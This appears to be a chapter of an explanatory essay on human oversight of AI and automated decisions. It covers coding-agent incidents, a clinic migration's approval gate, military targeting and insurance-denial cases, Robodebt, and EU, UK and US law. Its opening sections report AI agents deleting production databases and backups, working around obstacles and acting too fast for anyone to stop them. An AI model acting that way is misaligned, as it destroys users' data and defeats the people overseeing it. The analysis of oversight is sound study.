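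A *stop control* has to act on the running program or revoke its passwords. Yue's chat messages could work only if the agent read and obeyed them. An agent can also act too fast for anyone to stop it, as with the deletion at PocketOS. The agent that followed the junctions deleted more than 400 files a second, so a developer who took ten seconds to react would have lost over 4,000.

Most of these users recovered by undoing what the agent had done. In November 2026, the professor got back a year of lecture notes through Dropbox, an online storage service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Undoing a change works best when the spare copy is somewhere the agent cannot reach, and it is possible only for a limited time. If the clinic's agent deleted the old database at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour window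 for restoring it would close on Sunday evening, before the branch opened and anyone noticed the wrong times.

### Where the clinic should put its gate

The main approval gate belongs before step 10, which connects the booking website, although the deletion in step 12 looks like the most dangerous step of the migration. Until step 10, the clinic can discard the new database and start again. After that, the new database collects bookings that exist nowhere else, and step 11 sends text messages that the clinic cannot unsend.

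| Steps | Limit on the agent | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Its account can read the old database and write only to the new one | The contractor sets up the account |
| 7 | It shows the old and new times of ten appointments from each site, then waits | The receptionist compares the branch's ten with the paper diary |
| 8–9 | It pauses if it needs a tool or data that the plan does not list | The manager approves or refuses the change |
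| Gate | It has no access to the booking website yet | The manager decides whether to go live |
| 10–11 | It switches on reminders for one day's patients first | The branch confirms those times |
| 12 | It has no permission to delete | The contractor deletes the old database a month later |

The permissions can't prevent the error in step 7, because the agent needs to write appointment times. The ten sample appointments would expose the error. The agent should also store the converted times beside the originals instead of overwriting them. Otherwise, if step 7 stopped halfway, some times would be converted and others not, with no easy way to tell which.

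If the agent notices that branch appointments now begin before dawn, the clinic would want it to depart from the plan by pausing and proposing a separate conversion for the branch. Continuing with step 7 would follow the plan but would be a mistake. If the agent instead changed the rule without telling the manager, the manager would have approved something that never happened.

### Training models to stop

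Developers can also try to make models less inclined to push past obstacles. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, says a model must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page document is meant to guide models from 2027.

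Under such a rule, PocketOS's agent would have reported the login problem and left the task unfinished. The user would have lost some time, which is far less serious than losing a database. The rule would have been less help to the developer whose agent followed the junctions, because that agent apparently did not detect that it was breaking any rule. Models also have to be trained to follow the code of conduct, and that training may not always work, so the rule cannot replace limits on the agent's account.

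### How common are these failures?

Incident reports cannot show how often agents depart from what was approved, because they record failures but not the jobs that went well. Four disasters would be alarming among ten thousand similar jobs but not among a billion. The reports also come from an unusual sample. Lemkin, Yue and Crane all posted their stories on social media, and journalists covered them. A developer who loses an afternoon's work to an agent may tell nobody, and a company may prefer to keep such a loss private.

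Deletions are also easy to notice, while an error like the clinic's may go unnoticed for weeks, and staff may then blame a colleague or the booking website. Public incident reports therefore probably overstate the share of failures that are sudden and dramatic. They also leave out cases where a reviewer refused a bad plan or a permission setting blocked a bad command, so they can't show how often those safeguards work.

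Public databases of incidents have the same gaps and add some errors. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. The news report in AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday. Crane dates it to the 24th. To estimate how often agents depart from what their users allowed, someone would have to check a random sample of all agent sessions, including the uneventful ones.

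## Case reports from war, health insurance and public benefits

Agents that make and carry out their own plans are recent, but armies, insurers and benefits offices have used software for years to recommend decisions that a person then formally makes. These people approved a target, a refusal to pay or a debt, often one of thousands, rather than a plan like the clinic's. Their employers decided how long they had for each decision, what information they saw and what happened if they disagreed.

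### Lavender

During its war in Gaza, the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In +972 Magazine's *Lavender*, published in April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers said that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

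The army did not require officers to check why Lavender had chosen someone or to look at the intelligence behind the choice. One officer quoted in Longreads (2024) said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. That check could catch some mistakes, because the armed groups' members are men, but it would not catch a case where Lavender had confused a man with a militant of the same name. According to the officers, the army knew that Lavender was wrong about roughly one person in ten, which would be 3,700 of the 37,000 people it marked.

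The army had given sweeping approval for using the lists, and +972 Magazine reported that staff treated the output as if it were a human decision. An officer could presumably refuse a target, but anyone who wanted to read the raw intelligence would have had to slow down the work without being asked to.

The Israeli army replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists, that such systems are only tools for analysts, and that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The rule could exist and the reported 20-second checks could still have happened, since armies don't always follow their own rules. Israel has apparently held nobody publicly responsible for a strike based on Lavender's marks, and nobody outside the army knows how many people died because Lavender marked someone wrongly.

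At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the same names would take 50 officers about nine weeks. The army could have assigned more officers or attacked fewer people.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers plan strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the war that began on 28 February 2026. The Decoder reports that Maven included Anthropic's model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

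That day, a US strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, while Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

The US military had earlier classified the building as part of a naval facility. In 2019 an analyst flagged changes at the site, but the people choosing targets never saw the note because the military's systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. By contrast, CNN's sources said the targeting platform repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence and that people ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

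Both accounts may be true, since a warning that information is old doesn't reveal that a building has become a school. If the analyst's note was the only clue, reviewers who had only the old information could not have known about the school and had little reason to doubt the target. If they also saw the warnings, they had a reason to look again and somebody decided not to. Looking again would probably have revealed the school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that public information showed a school there, and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance.

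Nobody has published how long the review of this target took. The average of one target every 86 seconds, based on a thousand targets in a day, is a poor guide to review time because many people work at once and officials had been developing possible Iranian targets for years. The Washington Post, as cited in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, reported that officials had added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. The published accounts also do not establish who approved the school as a target, or whether that person could have delayed the strike.

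Officials' explanations of the school strike have shifted. In March, those running the preliminary inquiry said new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. By September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review had told Bloomberg about flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) summarises Bloomberg's report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

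Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision.

The review could have been worthless even if all three are right. Software that accurately displays an outdated record is working as intended, but the person making the final decision may have only that record and a recommendation to go on.

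Investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures that went back years. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had neither released findings nor directly accepted blame, and Newsweek reported that the Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November. No official has publicly named anyone as responsible. Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). An AI check might well have caught this error if it compared target lists with current maps and images, but it would have helped much less if it used the same outdated records.

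### Cigna's bulk denials

In many US states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the insurer Cigna handled these reviews. Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness. If a claim doesn't match, the software marks it for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna. Former employees said that these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening any patient's file, and one said that it takes "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

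Internal documents recorded more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, which is more than 70 doctors working full time over those two months. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team created the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and mean hiring many more medical directors.

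Cigna's medical directors were formally allowed to refuse to sign, but they had little information that would give them a reason to. Cigna also sent them a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months.

One of that doctor's denials went to Nick van Terheyden, whose doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for suspected vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no earlier record of the deficiency. An independent doctor overruled both Cigna doctors seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so even if every appeal succeeded, most wrong denials would stand.

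Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and that, because the review happens after treatment, nobody loses care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

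This defence is partly right. If a policy excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, a reviewing doctor needs very little time to confirm that the codes don't match. But the software has already compared the codes, so the reviewer can add something only by looking at information the software didn't use, such as why van Terheyden's doctor wanted the test.

Patients sued Cigna. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), by Judge Dale Drozd, dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits but let some of them proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duties in running their health plans and had broken California law. Drozd had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and on that basis he wrote that doctors could not oversee the algorithm at 1.2 seconds a request. He also found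 that Cigna's reading of its plans, which he described as satisfied once a medical director "pushes the button" (quoted in Courthouse News), conflicted with the plans' plain language.

No court has yet decided whether Cigna broke the law. In their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, the two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to request permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

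### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, concerns whether staff could depart from a prediction. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a patient leaving hospital with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), by a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, describes the case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

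According to a report by the health news site STAT, summarised in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, managers set staff a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff could extend one person's stay only by shortening another's. Either way, a case manager who thought a patient needed another week had a strong reason not to say so, however much time they had to think about it.

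UnitedHealth Group denies any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, said the tool is a guide for families and care providers and is not used to decide coverage, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

The "90% error rate" that critics often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. In 1,000 denials, that would be two appeals and roughly two reversals. Patients with the clearest cases may be the most likely to appeal, so the figure is weak evidence about the other 998 denials.

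The surviving claims rest on a promise in UnitedHealth's insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins told the company to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions. She did not rule on whether the tool decides coverage. She also cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself prove that the denials were wrong or that the tool caused them.

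Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. That date could slip, because in September Elkins let the company amend its defence and asked both sides to propose new dates (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The time UnitedHealth's doctors spent on each decision is not yet public.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme has had the fullest official inquiry of these cases, although it used simple automation rather than advanced AI. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to find people it had supposedly overpaid in welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held only totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The software compared these totals with the earnings the person had reported. If the person did not supply payslips to explain a difference, it spread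 the total evenly across the fortnights.

Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year and then lost the job would have earned A$26,000 that year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. During the 13 fortnights without work, they correctly reported no income and received benefits. The software would assign A$1,000 of income to each of those fortnights and calculate a debt.

Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year and could ask employers for records. The automated system sent out as many as 20,000 letters a week, mostly without an officer checking the debt first, so officers' average time per decision was close to zero. Recipients now had to detect the errors themselves, which meant finding payslips that were sometimes years old.

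In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The former judge Catherine Holmes, who led a royal commission that reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and heard evidence from families whose relatives had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. A later inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants, including two former heads of department, had breached the public service's code of conduct.

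Anyone can understand the calculation, and some officials understood its flaw before the scheme began. Holmes's inquiry therefore shows that an institution can lose control of even a simple, transparent automated system by removing the people who would have noticed the errors and ignoring the ones who object.

### Who takes the blame

A person placed at the end of an automated process can take the blame when the system fails, even if they had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The blame that the person absorbs protects the system and its makers. In her 2019 paper on the idea, she discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot switched off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who were used to automation doing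 most of the flying, lost control. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

The idea fits these five cases less well than one might expect. ProPublica named some of the Cigna medical directors who signed the denial letters, but the patients are suing the company. In Australia, the blame reached ministers and heads of department. Nobody has publicly taken the blame for Lavender or Minab.

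The danger still exists at Minab, because saying that a human made the final decision directs attention to whoever approved the target. If that person saw an old record with no mention of a school, most of the fault lies with the people who failed to update the record or left the systems unconnected. Semafor's sources, who blamed humans and not AI, could have meant either group. The Pentagon would need to distinguish between them in its findings.

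### Tracking and tracing

Elish describes how blame can go wrong. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in a 2018 paper on autonomous weapons, ask when people have "meaningful human control" over a system at all. They set two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system, including the people and procedures around it, responds to the relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts. If a building has become a school, the system should stop treating it as a target.
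- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and recognises, or ought to recognise, their own moral responsibility for the result.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, and approval alone satisfies neither.

Robodebt failed the tracking condition because the law depended on fortnightly income, which the calculation could not respond to. It met the tracing condition fairly well because senior officials knew how the income averaging worked and should have known it was unlawful. Tracing made it possible to hold people responsible afterwards, but it did not prevent the debts.

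The Minab strike also failed the tracking condition. The analyst who knew about the school presumably did not know about the strike, and the people who approved the strike apparently did not know about the school. Whether it failed the tracing condition depends on facts the Pentagon has not published. If a commander knew that many records were years old and chose to skip the warnings, responsibility traces to that commander. If everyone reasonably believed somebody else had checked, responsibility may trace to nobody, or only to whoever designed the process.

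The tracking condition is hard to apply to Cigna's case because people disagree about which reasons are relevant. PxDx responds reliably to Cigna's coverage policy, so it tracks the relevant reasons well if the policy contains all of them, but not if a patient is also entitled to a doctor's judgement of the individual case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, which include the duty to spare civilians. Lavender therefore doesn't meet the condition just because a commander who accepts one wrong name in ten might think it did what he wanted. Under the tracing condition, responsibility at Cigna traces more easily to the people who built the process than to the doctors who signed, because Muney clearly understood PxDx.

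### Too much work, too little authority, or too much complexity

A reviewer may fail because the institution gave them too little time, information or power, or because nobody could have understood the system's output. An institution can repair the first kind of failure if it is willing to pay for it. These cases are mostly of the first kind:

| Case | What weakened the review | Possible repair |
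|---|---|---|
| Lavender | About 20 seconds per name and no duty to read the intelligence | More reviewers or fewer targets, and a duty to read it |
| Minab | An old record, a note that no reviewer saw and warnings that people skipped | Block approval of any target whose record nobody has recently re-verified |
| Cigna | Batches of denials, signed without the patient's file | One signature per claim, with the file open |
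| nH Predict (alleged) | A target that penalised disagreement with the prediction | Drop the target and count how often staff depart from the prediction |
| Robodebt | No officer checked most debts | Require evidence of fortnightly income before claiming a debt |

Lavender and nH Predict come closest to the second kind, since their predictions draw on many details about a person in ways that the reviewer can't easily follow. But the reviewer can check a prediction against facts outside the system without knowing how the software made it. An intelligence officer can read the evidence about a man, and a doctor can examine a patient.

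These changes would not make the reviewers reliable. Experiments on approval prompts suggest that people tend to accept what a machine proposes even when they have enough time. The institutions also have reasons to resist the changes, because slower review would have cost Cigna money and slowed down the two armies, which used the systems in large part for speed, as Cigna did to save money.

As with incident reports about agents, failures that an outsider can recognise are more likely to enter the public record. For example, a school is visible from above, and a payslip can disprove a debt. The record contains few mistakes that even a careful expert could not have recognised, but this is therefore only weak evidence that such mistakes are rare. They may become more common as institutions use AI for decisions that their own staff could not make.

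## Legal requirements for human decisions and responsibility

Cigna's lawyers say its medical directors reviewed the claims they denied, while the patients argue that nobody can review a claim in 1.2 seconds. To settle such a dispute, a court needs some idea of what a human decision involves. Some laws describe what a reviewer must be able to do, and others describe when a decision counts as a human one. Nearly all these laws deal with single decisions or outputs, so it is often unclear how they apply to someone who approves a plan.

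### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and border control, as well as safety components of products such as lifts. The Act calls the company that develops and sells a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer".

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

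The fourth paragraph lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies.
- Remain aware of automation bias. This clause is weak, because a person can know about the bias and still have it.
- Interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available.
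- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state". In the clinic's migration, a stop button that left half the appointment times converted would not meet this standard.

The list resembles Passi and Singh's four conditions for meaningful review but does not mention time. It also describes abilities rather than results. A provider must enable people to notice faults, but the article does not specify what share they must catch.

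Only the fifth paragraph requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Requiring separate checks is sensible, because Carro and colleagues found that discussion did not make groups of judges more accurate. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph may still make the same mistake. EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities on the grounds that two checks would be disproportionate, and these authorities are among the most likely users of such systems.

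### The deployer's duties and the new dates

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers who control the input data must make sure it is relevant and representative. All deployers must monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and report serious incidents. They must also keep the system's logs, inform workers before using the system on them, and tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

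The duty to provide authority and support could matter more in practice than anything in Article 14. If an employer disciplined staff for departing from an algorithm's prediction, as critics allege UnitedHealth did, it would be hard to argue that those staff had the authority to oversee the algorithm. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, though the article does not define the term.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the duties for the first group in this table would have begun:

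| High-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

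A private company that starts using a hiring system in November 2027 might therefore never have to comply, provided the system's design stays much the same. Developers often replace the model inside an AI agent, so whether an agent stays exempt may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

The amendment also softened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", but now they only have to take measures to support its development.

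### When a human decision counts under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, whether or not the software counts as AI. This could matter for a scheme like Robodebt, whose income averaging may be too simple to fall under the AI Act.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

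Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, which gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer. European data protection authorities warned in 2018 guidelines that a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links a later €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22.

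The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it gave only a broad outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its clients chose whether to lend.

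The CJEU held that the score was an automated decision if it played a "determining role" in whether the person got credit. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the CJEU reasoned, there would be a gap in OQ's legal protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

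This test depends on how strongly the bank relies on the score, not on how long an employee spent on the application. Near-total agreement with the score does not prove careless review, since the score may be good and the employee thorough. But on the court's reasoning, the score could still count as the decision. A supplier therefore cannot rely on a person at another company formally making the decision.

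The judgment does not specify how much human involvement is enough, and it left the German court to decide whether a national law authorised the scoring. The European Commission later proposed changing Article 22. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a compromise text in the Council of the EU appeared to drop that change. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that the wider package of amendments still had to pass through the legislature.

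### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

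The new law treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, explains what this means. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
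- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer must be meaningfully involved in every decision. If a company spot-checks one decision in ten, the other nine remain solely automated. The review must also come before the company applies the decision to the person, so a later appeal does not count. Having designed the system does not count either. The ICO gives an example of meaningful involvement in which a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning.

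Under these criteria, the Cigna denials would probably have counted as solely automated if the doctors signed them in batches without opening the files, as former employees said. But the criteria cover how people carry out a review, not whether it catches mistakes, so a trained manager with full authority who reads everything and still misses most errors would meet them.

The guidance is not yet final. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed it as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. In *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects that courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, which would give it more weight than ordinary guidance.

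### Two American rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but it has rules for particular kinds of decision. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, state-regulated health plans and insurers may not let software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

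The California law is narrower than Article 14 but more specific because it states who decides and what that person must consider. It restricts software only where a mistake would deprive the patient of care, so an insurer can still let software approve claims by itself. The law sets no minimum review time, but a doctor who never opened the file would find it hard to claim they had considered the patient's history.

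The US military's rule is much looser. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive is written for weapons, so it is less clear how far it applies to software like Maven, which recommends targets that people then attack by other means. It is also department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without Congress.

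### Green's objection

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, argued in 2022 that rules like these can make things worse. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the policies require people to judge when an algorithm is wrong and correct it, which, on the evidence, they mostly cannot do. Second, if the human check does not work, requiring it gives the public a false sense of security and helps to justify an algorithm that might otherwise be unacceptable. It also lets agencies and vendors shift blame to the employee at the end of the process, the "moral crumple zone" that Elish described.

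Experiments since then support much of the first claim. Anthropic's testers blocked only about 14% of dangerous commands, and when the model was wrong, Shi and colleagues' volunteers did worse with its help than without it. But the claim is too strong if it covers every kind of review. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers did better when they saw the AI's evidence without its verdict, at least until they had more practice. A reviewer with independent knowledge, such as the clinic's receptionist, may do better still.

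According to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*, many organisations that recruit with automated tools claimed to include human review, which would take them outside the UK's restrictions. The review was often inconsistent or superficial, and applicants did not know that software was in effect deciding. These organisations had a legal incentive to involve a person but much less incentive to make the review useful.

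The UK's reform may reduce this incentive, because a company can now automate many decisions openly if it provides the safeguards. Applicants might then at least know that no human made the decision and that they could ask for human intervention. However, more people will face decisions that no human has reviewed.

### Designing for unreliable reviewers

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, starts from a similar worry but wants to redesign oversight rather than abandon it. In a paper on the AI Act, he argues that institutions should assume overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated, much as constitutions guard against officials abusing their power. He calls this "institutionalised distrust" and derives six principles from it: overseers should justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively, have limited powers, answer to courts and other bodies, and work transparently.

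Laux also distinguishes oversight that forms part of a decision, such as a doctor's signature that completes a denial, from oversight that corrects a decision afterwards, such as an appeals panel. The two need different protections. For example, requiring doctors to write a reason for each denial would make batch signing harder, while an appeals panel mainly needs independence and enough cases to reveal a pattern. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so a panel that saw only appeals would have missed most of the company's denials.

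These principles are reasonable, but the evidence for them comes mostly from other institutions, and some require a lot of resources. Collective decisions help only if the reviewers don't all make the same mistakes. A written reason can also become a formality, since staff may paste the same sentence into every case or ask an AI system to write one.

Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Manheim and Homewood similarly argue that any organisation relying on a human in the loop should provide a "substantive argument" that the system as built achieves control. They also object that the AI Act presents oversight as effective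 without evidence and leaves standards bodies to define meaningful oversight.

Such proof is hard to get. If an agency plants 50 faulty decisions among its normal work and the reviewers catch 45, their true catch rate on faults like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%, which might be good enough. But if only one decision in 1,000 is normally faulty, a test with 50 faults at the usual frequency would need 50,000 decisions. Making faults more common would shorten the test, but people catch a larger share of faults when faults are common, so the measured catch rate would probably be too high. The agency could instead spread the planted faults over many months of real work, but it would then have to start using the system before it had the proof.

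A rough test with planted faults still seems better than none. If reviewers catch only a fifth of them when faults are common, they are unlikely to do better when faults are rare, and the agency should not rely on them. The AI Act already requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively". The missing standards could require such a test to show this, but nobody currently has to publish a catch rate.

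### Who is responsible after an approval

The AI Act gives the provider most of the responsibility for oversight, as the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains in a talk summarised in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues. The provider chooses the oversight measures, and the deployer supplies and supports the people who carry them out. Under Article 25, a deployer that uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, may itself become a provider and take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 14. Many companies that build agents on someone else's model could be in this position without realising it.

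An employee who approves an output is normally neither provider nor deployer, so the AI Act's fines fall on the companies. Similarly, under data protection law, the "controller" (the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data) is responsible for complying with the rules and must be able to prove that it does. An employee's approval is the controller's own act and does not move the responsibility to the employee. Data protection roles don't match those in the AI Act, though. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) points out that Uber had built its own system and still owed its drivers meaningful human involvement.

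Using an agent does not remove this responsibility either. In October the ICO's director of technology regulation said that agents' autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance" (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). In 2024 a Canadian tribunal reached a similar conclusion about a chatbot that gave an Air Canada passenger wrong information about fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay.

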